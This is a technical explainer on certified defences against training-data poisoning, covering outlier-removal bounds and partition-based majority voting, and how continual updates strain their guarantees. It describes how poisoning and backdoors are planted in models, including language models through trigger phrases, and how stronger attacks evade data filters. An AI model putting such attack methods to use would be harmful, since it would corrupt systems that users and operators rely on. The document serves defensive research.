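# Certified defences against training-data poisoning, and whether they hold for models that keep updating

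## What a poisoning certificate promises and what continual updates change

In a data-poisoning attack, an attacker inserts, removes or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. A certified defence is a training method with a proof that, if the attacker has changed no more than a stated amount of data, a particular prediction stays the same or the average error stays below a stated level. The proved statement is called a certificate. Most certificates concern a dataset collected once and a model trained on it once. Many deployed models keep learning after release, often from data that their users supply, and it is not obvious that the proofs apply to them.

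A spam filter, for example, learns from emails labelled "spam" or "not spam", so anyone who can send mail can write part of its training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists a case from around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam classifier and get later malicious mail past it. Access is often easy to get. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that an attacker can inject data into a system that trains on user data just by creating an account.

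### Attacks with and without a trigger

In a triggerless attack, the attacker changes only the training data. The model then fails on ordinary inputs, either broadly or on a few inputs the attacker picked in advance.

A backdoor attack has a further step at test time. The poisoned examples teach the model to link a pattern, the trigger, with a behaviour, and the attacker later submits an input that contains the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so routine evaluation tends to miss backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in language models that they trained from scratch. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).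 A hundred such documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, but after training on 250, models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

To certify a model against a triggerless attack, the defender compares two models, one trained on clean data and one on poisoned data, on the same input. A backdoor attack also changes the input, so a guarantee for the original email does not automatically extend to that email with a trigger pasted in. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, therefore give the attacker a separate allowance for changes to the test input. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, include no such allowance and treat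 triggers as one possible result of poisoned training. Their approach is still useful against backdoors, because a certificate computed on the input that contains the trigger shows that poison within the budget did not cause the model's answer to that input.

### What a proof adds to a test

Testing a defence against existing attacks can make it look much safer than it is. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that discard odd-looking points before training. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, but attacks they designed to evade them did. By adding poison equal to 3% of the data, these new attacks raised the test error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

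A filter that removes points far from their nearest neighbours will keep a poisoned point if the attacker puts a few more poisoned points right beside it. For filters that are harder to fool this way, the attacker can write the filter's rule into the attack as a constraint and search for the most damaging points that satisfy it.

A defender who had run only the older attacks would have concluded that the filters worked. More testing helps, but it cannot rule out a successful attack, because the space of possible attacks is close to limitless, as Steinhardt and colleagues argue.

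A certificate replaces the list with a statement about every attack of a given size. Write $D$ for the training set, $x$ for an input and $f(D, x)$ for the prediction on $x$ of a model trained on $D$. A certificate for $x$ with budget $r$ is a proof that

$$f(D', x) = f(D, x) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } |D \,\triangle\, D'| \le r,$$

where $|D \,\triangle\, D'|$ measures how far apart the two datasets are. Nobody checks the datasets $D'$ one by one. The proof comes from the structure of the training method: if many models vote and each one trains on its own separate part of the data, for example, then one inserted sample can reach only one vote.

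The guarantee does not depend on the attacker's skill. It holds even when the attacker knows the architecture, the dataset, the order of training and the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run), as Ghitu and Wicker assume. The dataset being used can also be poisoned already. If it contains at most $r$ changes, the unseen clean dataset is one of the $D'$ in the formula, so a model trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. The mathematics does not determine $r$, so the defender has to choose it by judging how much data an attacker could plausibly have changed. The proof does not cover an attacker who makes more than $r$ changes.

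### Counting the poison

The limit on the attacker is the poisoning budget. Its most common unit is the symmetric difference, which is the smallest number of insertions and removals that turn one dataset into the other. Take a training set of three emails:

| | Clean dataset | Poisoned dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email A | spam | spam |
| Email B | spam | not spam |
| Email C | not spam | not spam |

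The attacker has flipped one label. Getting from the left column to the right requires removing "B, spam" and inserting "B, not spam", so the symmetric difference is two. If the attacker had left B alone and added a fourth email, it would have been one. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) states this rule for any altered sample, whether its label or content changed. A certificate with a budget of nine therefore covers nine inserted emails but only four altered ones.

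Other works measure the attacker's budget differently, so readers can easily misread one paper's numbers in another's units. Rose and Oprea count each altered sample once, allow no insertions or removals, and cap how far each sample's features and label may move. Steinhardt and colleagues express the budget as a fraction of the clean dataset. They allow only additions because systems collect new data all the time, while changing old records would require a break-in.

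Whether the number of poisoned examples or their fraction of the training data better reflects the danger is partly an empirical question. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number decided the outcome, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Results from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) were more mixed. With 100,000 clean examples, the model Qwen3-8B learned a planted habit of answering Michael in German from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once training batches averaged less than one poisoned example each, but with 1,500 the habit persisted alongside 400,000 clean examples. A certificate's validity does not depend on resolving this question, since it covers the worst placement of the poison as well as the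 typical one, but the answer affects how large a poisoning budget is worth certifying against.

### One prediction or the average

The formula above describes a pointwise certificate, which covers the prediction on one particular input. A distributional certificate covers average loss or accuracy over many inputs. Steinhardt and colleagues give a distributional certificate, an approximate upper bound on test loss that assumes, among other things, that training and test data are statistically similar. Average loss can be low even when the model fails badly on one input, so an attacker who cares about a single email can succeed without violating the bound.

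Pointwise certificates guarantee that poisoning would not have changed a prediction, but the prediction may be wrong. As Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". This can still be the guarantee one wants for a loan or parole decision, because it shows that nobody forced the outcome by tampering with the data.

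The certified radius of a prediction is the largest budget for which the proof holds. If the radius is nine, an attacker with a budget of nine samples cannot change the prediction, but one with a budget of ten might also fail. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have at least that radius. Suppose a filter classifies four of five test emails correctly, with radii of 12, 7, 6 and 2, and misclassifies the fifth, with a radius of 15. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, but its certified accuracy is 60% at a budget of five and 20% at a budget of ten. The fifth email never counts towards certified accuracy, despite having the largest radius, because that radius certifies a wrong prediction.

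Terminology varies between papers. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, call this share the "certified fraction" and use "certified accuracy" for the lowest accuracy that any single attack could cause. In their example, an attacker can flip either of two test predictions but not both. Neither input has a certificate, so the share is 0%, yet accuracy cannot fall below 50%. On three image datasets, the two measures differed by less than one percentage point for a budget of one. They did not measure the gap at larger budgets, where the exact calculation requires a lot of computation.

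Wang and colleagues also raise a problem that grows over time for defences that estimate their votes by random sampling. Each certificate has a small chance of being false, and the usual error bound covers only a test set of fixed size. A service that answers queries indefinitely will eventually exceed that size.

### Models that keep learning

A continual update is any change to a deployed model's weights from data that arrived after deployment. Attackers have already exploited such updates. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and the company took it down within a day, after users poisoned it. NIST notes that in this case, the Gmail case and an attack on the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, the attackers created their poison after the model's release and counted on later updates to include it.

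The simplest way to keep a model updated is periodic retraining. Every week or month, the operator adds new records to the dataset and retrains on all of it. Industrial plants do something similar with the detectors that watch their control systems for attacks, often retraining them on recent data because sensor readings drift. An attacker can feed in false readings while that data is being collected, and the detector learns to accept them.

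In step-by-step learning there may be no stored dataset at all. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, write it as

$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, z_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the current weights and $z_t$ for the newest datapoint. A stripped-down version of their toy example is a running average, $\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\theta_t + \eta z_t$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, a poisoned point enters with a weight of 10%, and after 20 further updates it still has a weight of about 1.2%. Its influence shrinks but never reaches zero.

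Large networks do not follow such a neat formula, but a similar fading occurs. When Souly and colleagues continued training a backdoored model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. Fading does not guarantee that the model will recover, though. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) poisoned just one task in a sequence of image tasks, and the model got worse both at earlier tasks and at learning new ones.

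Finally, one user's data can strongly influence an update. In federated learning, many devices or organisations each train on their own data and send the resulting weight changes to a central server, so a compromised participant controls an entire weight change rather than a single training sample. Commercial systems may be moving some way in this direction. The company Cursor updates its coding model Composer by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to a reward, in this case based on how users respond. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from user interactions. With that much data, most individuals have little influence. But Cursor is also exploring versions for specific organisations, where one customer's staff would supply far more of the training signal.

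These updates strain four assumptions that a single training run satisfies almost for free. Each yields a question to put to any certified defence:

- Does the guarantee require a fixed dataset? Suppose a prediction has a radius of nine on Monday and the operator adds 1,000 honest samples on Tuesday. The new dataset lies at a distance of 1,000 from the old one, so Monday's certificate does not apply to Tuesday's model, even with no attacker present. Can the defender issue a new certificate, and at what cost?
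- Does the budget stay fixed as time passes? Someone who inserts five samples a month exceeds a budget of nine in the second month. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) argues that a sample count is a poor measure of effort when adding more poison is cheap, and proposes limits on how early the poisoning began and how long it lasted. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) caps the size of each attack and separately counts how many tasks the attacker hits. Is the budget per update, per user or for the lifetime of the model?
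- Does the attacker act only once? Bose and colleagues found that earlier certificates all assume an attacker who poisons the data before training starts. A user of a live model can look at its answers before choosing the next sample. Does the proof allow for that?
- Can the defender repeat the training exactly? Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seed, so that the same set of data always produces the same model. In a stream, the order of arrival shapes the result. Composer adds a further complication, because its training data come almost entirely from interactions with the current version of the model. One poisoned sample could change the weights, then the model's answers, then what honest users do in reply. How many samples has the attacker changed in that case, one or all the ones that came after it?

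## A bound on test loss after outlier removal

Steinhardt and colleagues published the first certified defence against poisoning in 2017. It covers a common procedure: the defender removes training points that look like outliers, then fits a linear classifier to the rest. The certificate is distributional, so it bounds only the average test loss.

### Two rules for removing outliers

An attacker who knows the defender's algorithm and all $n$ clean examples adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned ones. Without a filter, even one extreme point can sometimes change a linear model arbitrarily. The defender therefore trains only on points inside an accepted region $\mathcal{F}$.

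Each example has a feature vector $x$ and a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Write $\mu_y$ for the centre (the average) of the class with label $y$, and $\mu_{-y}$ for the centre of the other class. Steinhardt and colleagues combine two rules:

$$\text{sphere: } \|x-\mu_y\| \le r_y \qquad\qquad \text{slab: } |\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y$$

The sphere rule discards an email labelled "spam" if it is too far from the average spam email in any direction. The slab rule measures distance only along the line that joins the two class centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. The defender chooses the thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$, for example so that 30% of the data falls outside.

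Both rules need the class centres. With a fixed rule, the poison does not affect the centres. In the main experiments, the defender knows the true centres, which no real defender does. With a data-dependent rule, the defender computes the centres from the training set, including the poison, so the attacker can move the filter as well as the model.

### From test loss to a game

The classifier has a weight vector $\theta$ and labels a point $x$ with the sign of $\langle\theta,x\rangle$. Training minimises the hinge loss, $\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max(0,\,1-y\langle\theta,x\rangle)$, which makes the classifier a support vector machine. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified point, so an average loss of 0.07 means an error rate of at most 7%.

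The defender wants to know the highest test loss that any attack could cause. Computing this directly is very hard, because the poison affects test loss only through the weights that training produces. Steinhardt and colleagues make the problem manageable with three replacements:

1. They replace test loss with average training loss on the clean data. The two are close if the dataset is large and the weights are kept small.
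2. They add the training loss on the poisoned points. Loss is never negative, so this can only raise the total. The attacker now maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises.
3. They let the defender train on all the clean data, including clean points that the filter would have removed.

The worst test loss is then at most, approximately,

$$\mathbf{M}=\max_{\mathcal{D}_p\subseteq\mathcal{F}}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p),$$

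where $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the clean data, $\mathcal{D}_p$ is the poison and $L$ adds up the loss over a dataset. In this game the attacker moves first and the defender trains in response. Swapping the order lets the attacker see the model before choosing the poison. That can only help the attacker, so the swapped game gives an upper bound on $\mathbf{M}$.

The swap also makes the attacker's problem easy. Against a fixed model, the most damaging choice is to put all $\epsilon n$ points at the one accepted location with the highest loss. So for any $\theta$ at all,

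$$\mathbf{M}\ \le\ U(\theta)=\frac{L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c)}{n}+\epsilon\, w(\theta),$$

where $w(\theta)$ is the loss of the worst accepted point under the weights $\theta$.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data, and the worst point that can pass the filter has a loss of 1.5. With 3% poison, the bound is $0.05+0.03\times1.5=0.095$. A tighter filter lowers the second term.

The algorithm searches for a $\theta$ that makes $U$ small, starting from zero weights. In each round it finds the accepted point with the highest loss under the current weights, records $U$, and takes a gradient step that reduces the loss on the clean data and on that point. After $\epsilon n$ rounds, the lowest recorded $U$ is the certificate.

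The $\epsilon n$ worst points the algorithm finds form an attack of the allowed size. Training on them gives a lower bound on $\mathbf{M}$, because a real attack achieves it. The gap between the two bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its sequence of models did per round than the best single model chosen in hindsight. This regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\epsilon n}$, up to a constant. A defender therefore gets both a bound and an attack that nearly reaches it, and can see how loose the bound is.

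### Digits, dogs, fish and film reviews

The experiments used three small binary classification tasks: handwritten 1s against 7s from the MNIST dataset (13,007 training images), photographs of dogs against fish (the Dogfish dataset, 1,800 images), and positive against negative film reviews from IMDB (25,000 reviews). The poison percentages are relative to the clean data.

| Task | Class centres | Poison | Test error without poison | Highest test error from an attack |
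| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 1 vs 7 | true | 30% | about 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | about 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST 1 vs 7 | from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

Steinhardt and colleagues certified that test error could not exceed 7% on MNIST and 10% on Dogfish. The strongest attacks they found produced test error well below those limits.

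IMDB was far easier to attack, even when the defender knew the true centres. Its reviews have 89,527 word-count features, most of them irrelevant to whether the review is positive. These enlarge the accepted region without moving the two classes further apart, so an attacker has many ways to build a harmful review that passes. The bound was also looser on text because it allows fractional word counts, which real reviews can't have. It is still valid, but it overstates the harm an attacker could do with real reviews.

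The last two rows show how much estimating the centres from poisoned data weakens the defence. On MNIST, the attack put nearly all the poison in one place. This shifted one class centre and rotated the slab, which then accepted points far on the wrong side of the other class. With poison at 5% or less, the defence still held on MNIST, with a worst training loss of 0.12.

That second result is weaker than a proof. For the data-dependent rule, the algorithm has to search over the ways the attacker could divide the poison between up to four locations. It searches by random sampling, which can miss the true maximum. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee in this case, though it often gave good bounds in practice.

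### What the bound assumes

The first assumption is that the loss is convex, so training reaches the lowest possible training loss from any starting point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, and the upper bound would no longer hold. The Dogfish experiment suggests a partial way round this. Its 2,048 features came from a pretrained image network, Inception-v3, and only the linear classifier on top was trained. The same arrangement would work with a much larger pretrained model, provided that nobody poisoned its weights and they stay frozen, because fine-tuning the whole network would make the loss non-convex.

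The filter must also keep most of the clean data that matters, or the third replacement fails. This requirement conflicts with security, since a stricter filter restricts the attacker more. A threshold that discards 30% of the clean data may be too strict, and the proof does not quantify the error this introduces.

Finally, the test data must come from the same distribution as the clean training data. Even then, the first replacement has a margin of error. If $\rho$ is the largest allowed length of the weight vector and $R$ the largest length of an example, then with probability $1-\delta$ the gap between training and test loss is at most

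$$\rho R\left(\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right).$$

A model can reach zero hinge loss only if $\rho R$ is at least 1. With $\rho R=1$, the 1,800 Dogfish images and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.08, nearly as large as the certified loss. The real gap was probably much smaller, but a strict certificate would have to include the margin.

The algorithm is also hard to use in practice because it needs the clean data as input, and a defender who could separate that data from the poison would not need a defence. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to compare defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, and say that it does not guarantee the performance of a deployed system.

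### Poison that looks normal

A year later, the same three researchers built the stronger attacks on spam and film-review classifiers described in the previous section. These attacks exploit the assumption that a poisoned point looks unusual on its own. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) identifies the same weakness in sanitising defences in general, which rely on poison lying far from clean data.

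Koh and colleagues tested the sphere and slab rules along with three other filters. These removed points that were far from their nearest neighbours, that did not fit the main directions of variation in the data, or that had a high loss under a model trained on all the data. Tight clusters of poison tend to get past all three. Clustering also need not weaken the attack. For support vector machines and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues proved that if some set of poisoned points can produce a given model, then copies of just two points, one per class, can produce it too. The proof requires the accepted region for each class to be convex and stay fixed.

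To get past the loss filter, the attacker first picks "decoy" weights, which have a high test error but fit the training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poisoned points that pull training towards those weights and have a low loss under them. The 2017 attack didn't use decoys, and the loss filter held it to a 10% error on the Enron spam dataset. With decoys, the error reached about 24%. One version of the decoy attack reached a 17% error in 27 seconds, while Koh and colleagues' gradient-based attack, which uses no decoys, took 286 minutes.

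These results are consistent with the certificate, which allows the attacker to use any point in the accepted region, however ordinary it looks. The 2017 method had failed to certify the two vulnerable datasets, Enron and IMDB. With 3% poison and a filter that removed only 5% of each class, the gradient-based attack had no appreciable effect on the MNIST digits and raised the Dogfish error from 1% to 8%.

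Keeping weights small, as advised, also had a drawback in the later experiments. Small weights bring training and test loss closer together, as the first replacement requires. But when Koh and colleagues constrained the spam classifier's weights more tightly, test error under attack generally rose, because the model became less able to fit both the poison and the clean data.

### The same filter on a stream

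If the operator of a spam filter removes outliers with a fixed rule and retrains from scratch every month, part of the guarantee carries over. The bound covers every set of $\epsilon n$ accepted points, however the attacker chose them, so watching the deployed model between runs does not help an attacker exceed it, provided that honest users send the same mail whatever the model does. The order of arrival does not matter, because the bound concerns the lowest achievable training loss on the whole dataset. Neither result carries over to a learner that takes one small step per email, because its weights need not minimise the loss on any stored dataset. Certifying such a learner requires a different argument.

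The outlier rule is harder to keep safe. An operator whose data changes over time will want to recompute the class centres from recent mail. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied attacks on a detector that accepts any point within a fixed radius of a moving average. The best attack places each new point at the edge of the accepted sphere, on the side facing the target. Each point moves the centre slightly towards the target, so the attacker can place the next one a little further out.

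How fast this works depends on how much the detector remembers. If it keeps a fixed window of $n$ points, then $i$ poisoned points move the centre by $i/n$ radii. If it keeps everything it has ever seen, the shift is at most $\ln(1+i/n)$. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points and then receives only poison, the cost to the attacker is as follows:

| Shift of the centre | Poison needed, fixed window | Poison needed, unlimited memory |
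| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | at least 1,700 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | at least 6,400 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | at least 19,000 |

Unlimited memory is much safer, but it stops the detector from adapting to legitimate changes in the data, which was the reason for updating it. The attack also worked on real web traffic. With a window of 250 requests and 20 kinds of exploit, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the window to make the detector accept the exploit.

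Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic helps far more than lengthening the memory. If a fraction $\nu$ of new points is poisoned, the centre's expected shift never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. At 5% poison that is about 0.05 radii. This assumes that honest points keep the same average and that the detector accepts all of them. Once the sphere has moved far enough to reject honest points, poison makes up a larger share of the accepted points, and the centre moves faster. Kloft and Laskov address this by halting updates and restoring a safe state when false alarms exceed a set rate. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the bound at 5% poison rises only to about 0.06 radii.

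The operator could instead compute the centres once, from data known to be clean, and keep them fixed. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, tested such fixed filters on a logistic-regression model that updated after every example, with attackers supplying 10% of the stream. The slab rule did best on all four datasets. IMDB again had the highest error, and under the weaker filters the attack caused more mistakes than there were poisoned examples.

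Their theory shows why the threshold matters. Each update pushes the weights along the direction of the new example. If the accepted region for either class has the origin in its interior, it includes short vectors in every direction, and the attacker can quickly steer the model to any chosen target. With a tight enough slab, the attacker cannot reach some targets with any amount of poison. This guarantee rules out particular models but does not limit the loss.

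Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also constructed two extreme cases, both with 10% poison and a filter that only limits the length of each example. In a one-dimensional task, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In a task with 10,000 dimensions, where each clean example is informative about only one dimension, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

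An attacker cannot shift a frozen filter, but the filter goes out of date. As unpoisoned mail changes, more of it falls outside the old region, and eventually the filter discards the examples most useful for training. This drift also breaks the first step of the derivation, even without an attacker, because low loss on last month's mail no longer implies low loss on next month's.

The hinge loss on one email can be as high as $1+\rho R$, which is at least 2 for any model able to reach zero loss. If 5% of next month's mail is of a new kind about which nothing is known, the guaranteed bound has to rise by roughly 0.1 or more, which is larger than the entire bound of 0.07 certified for the MNIST digits.

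## Majority votes over separate parts of the training data

A defender can train many models on different parts or random samples of the data and take their majority vote. According to Rose and Oprea, this is the most popular route to provable robustness against poisoning. Unlike the outlier bound, it does not require a convex loss or a clean copy of the data. It works with deep networks and gives a pointwise certificate for each prediction.

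### One sample, one vote

Levine and Feizi call their version Deep Partition Aggregation, or DPA. It works as follows:

1. A hash function $h$ turns each training sample $t$ into a whole number, and the sample goes to partition number $h(t) \bmod k$.
2. The defender trains one base model on each of the $k$ partitions.
3. Given an input $x$, every base model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the lower index wins.

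Let $c$ be the winning class and $n_c$ its number of votes. The certified radius is

$$r(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$, and 0 otherwise.

To prove this, suppose that $r$ insertions and removals separate the poisoned dataset from the clean one. Each changes the contents of exactly one partition, so at most $r$ partitions differ. A base model whose partition is the same in both datasets casts the same vote in both, so at most $r$ votes differ. At worst, a changed vote moves from $c$ to $c'$, which cuts $c$'s lead over $c'$ by two. After $r$ such changes, the lead is at least $n_c-n_{c'}-2r$. Class $c$ still beats $c'$ if this number is at least 0, or at least 1 when $c'$ wins ties. Solving for $r$ and taking the smallest bound over all rival classes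 gives the formula.

If 34 of 50 models vote cat, 10 vote dog and 6 vote for other classes, 12 poisoned samples could at worst turn 12 cat votes into dog votes, leaving cat and dog with 22 each. The radius is 12 if ties go to cat, because the prediction doesn't change, and 11 if ties go to dog.

An altered sample counts as two changes because its new content may hash to a different partition, in which case one partition loses a sample and another gains one.

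*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends DPA to cover backdoor triggers that make small changes to the test input. If the attacker has reached $R$ of $N$ partitions, a base model picked at random is affected with probability at most $R/N$. The method adds random noise to the test input and combines this probability with a bound on how much the noise hides the attacker's change.

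### Keeping the parts separate

The hash must depend only on the sample itself. If the defender instead assigned emails in order of arrival, the first to partition 1, the second to partition 2 and so on, an attacker who inserted one email at the front would push every later email into the next partition and change all the base models. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. This hash ignores the label, so an image with a flipped label stays in its partition and can change only one vote.

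An attacker who knows the hash can choose which partition each poisoned image goes into. The proof already allows for this because it assumes that every poisoned sample affects a different vote, which does more damage than putting all the poison in one partition, where it can affect only one vote.

Training also has to be deterministic. Two training runs on the same partition normally produce slightly different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the samples vary. The guarantee requires that an unchanged partition always produce the same vote, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seed. They give each partition its own seed, which makes the models' mistakes less alike. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, this raised the accuracy of the vote from 95.33% with one shared seed to 95.85%.

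The separation is easy to break by accident. The training code that Levine and Feizi adopted rescaled pixel values with constants computed from the whole training set, even when a model trained on only a small part of it. One poisoned image could have influenced every base model through those constants. Levine and Feizi corrected this by computing separate constants for each partition. A shared vocabulary or pretrained model creates the same problem, unless it comes from data that the attacker could not tamper with.

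The hash helps an operator who keeps updating a model, because new samples never move old ones to a different partition. But the operator can't continue training the old weights on new samples, because the vote would then depend on the order in which the samples arrived. Instead, the operator has to retrain each base model that has new data from scratch on its whole, sorted partition.

### More partitions, weaker models

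Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three image datasets: MNIST, this time with all ten digits; CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes; and GTSRB, with 39,209 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median radius in the table is the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images per partition | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
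| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

A vote can be much more accurate than the individual models. With 3,000 partitions, each MNIST model is trained on 20 images and is wrong about half the time, but the vote is right on 93% of test images. The correct digit usually gets the most votes because the wrong votes are spread over the nine other digits.

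The amount of poison a majority vote can be certified against depends on how much each model can learn from very little data. A model trained on fifty images reaches 77% accuracy on MNIST but only 23% on CIFAR-10. As a result, DPA certifies the median MNIST image against poison equal to 0.85% of the training set, but the median CIFAR-10 image against only 0.018%.

More partitions are still tempting, because the winner's lead can never exceed $k$ votes. No prediction can have a radius above $k/2$, so with 50 partitions even a unanimous vote certifies only 25 poisoned samples. Raising $k$ lifts this ceiling but leaves each base model with less data. The best choice depends on the budget, as Wang and colleagues found when they ran DPA again on CIFAR-10:

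| Budget | Certified accuracy, 50 partitions | Certified accuracy, 250 partitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 46.44% | 44.31% |
| 20 | 19.36% | 34.01% |
| 50 | 0% (above the ceiling) | 13.55% |

A defender guarding against ten poisoned images should use 50 partitions, which gives an ordinary accuracy of about 70%. Guarding against twenty calls for 250 partitions, which lowers ordinary accuracy to about 56%.

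The computing burden is moderate during training and heavier during prediction. Each base model trains quickly because its partition is small. Training all 3,000 MNIST models would take about 13.5 hours on one GPU, and a defender can train them in parallel. But every prediction requires running all 3,000 networks. Voting methods may also need thousands of times more data than a single classifier, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024).

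Some data, such as graphs, is hard to split. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tried DPA on graphs, where a model classifies nodes partly from their neighbours. The graph Cora-ML has seven classes of node, but with 281 partitions each base model had four labelled nodes on average, too few to cover every class. Even with 80 partitions, the vote was only about 40% accurate, against 79% for a single model trained on everything. Splitting the links worked no better, because with more than 50 partitions hardly any nodes were still connected.

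Gosch and colleagues addressed this by having each base model enlarge its own partition. The model predicts labels for more nodes, or predicts missing links, and then also trains on those predictions. The predictions are based only on that partition and on data assumed to be clean, so a poisoned label or link can still affect only one vote. This consistently improved the certificates across several graph datasets.

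The same trade-off appears outside standard benchmarks. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026), adding partitions lowered accuracy but made the attacker's intended errors rarer. These errors stayed below 1% with up to 15% of the data poisoned, but reached 28% with 40% poisoned. At these poisoning levels, almost every partition probably contains some poison, in which case no certificate would hold. DPA can evidently weaken some attacks that use far more poison than it can certify against.

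### When the attacker can change only labels

The certificates become much larger if the attacker can flip labels but cannot change the images. A company that takes its own photographs and pays strangers to label them might face such an attacker. Every base model can then learn from all the images, as long as it sees only the labels in its own partition.

SS-DPA is Levine and Feizi's variant for label-flipping attacks. The defender first trains one feature extractor on the whole training set, without labels, and all the base models share it. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, each base model is a linear classifier fitted to the extracted features and labels of one partition. Because the attacker can't insert or alter images, the defender can safely sort them and deal them out in turn instead of using a hash, which makes the partitions equal in size. The formula for the certified radius stays the same,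 but the radius now counts flipped labels.

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius (label flips) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 |

With 50 labelled images each, the CIFAR-10 base models are now right 76% of the time, up from 23%. The median radii for 50 and 250 partitions are very close to the maximum of $k/2$, so the defender can keep adding partitions with little loss of accuracy. An earlier defence, which takes a consensus over randomly flipped labels, certified a median of 175 flips on CIFAR-10.

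Levine and Feizi used the smallest possible partitions, with one labelled image in each, to tell MNIST 1s from 7s. They first sorted the images into two clusters without using labels. Each base model then votes for its labelled image's digit if the test image is in the same cluster, and for the other digit if not. The vote was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against flips of up to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (46%).

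Almost all the learning in that example took place before any labels were used. This is why the certificates are so large, but it is also their weak point, because one inserted image could change the shared feature extractor or the clusters, and through them every vote. A service that trains on what its users upload can't normally rule that out, so it would have to use either ordinary DPA, with its much smaller radii, or a feature extractor that it trusts for other reasons.

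### Getting a larger radius from the vote

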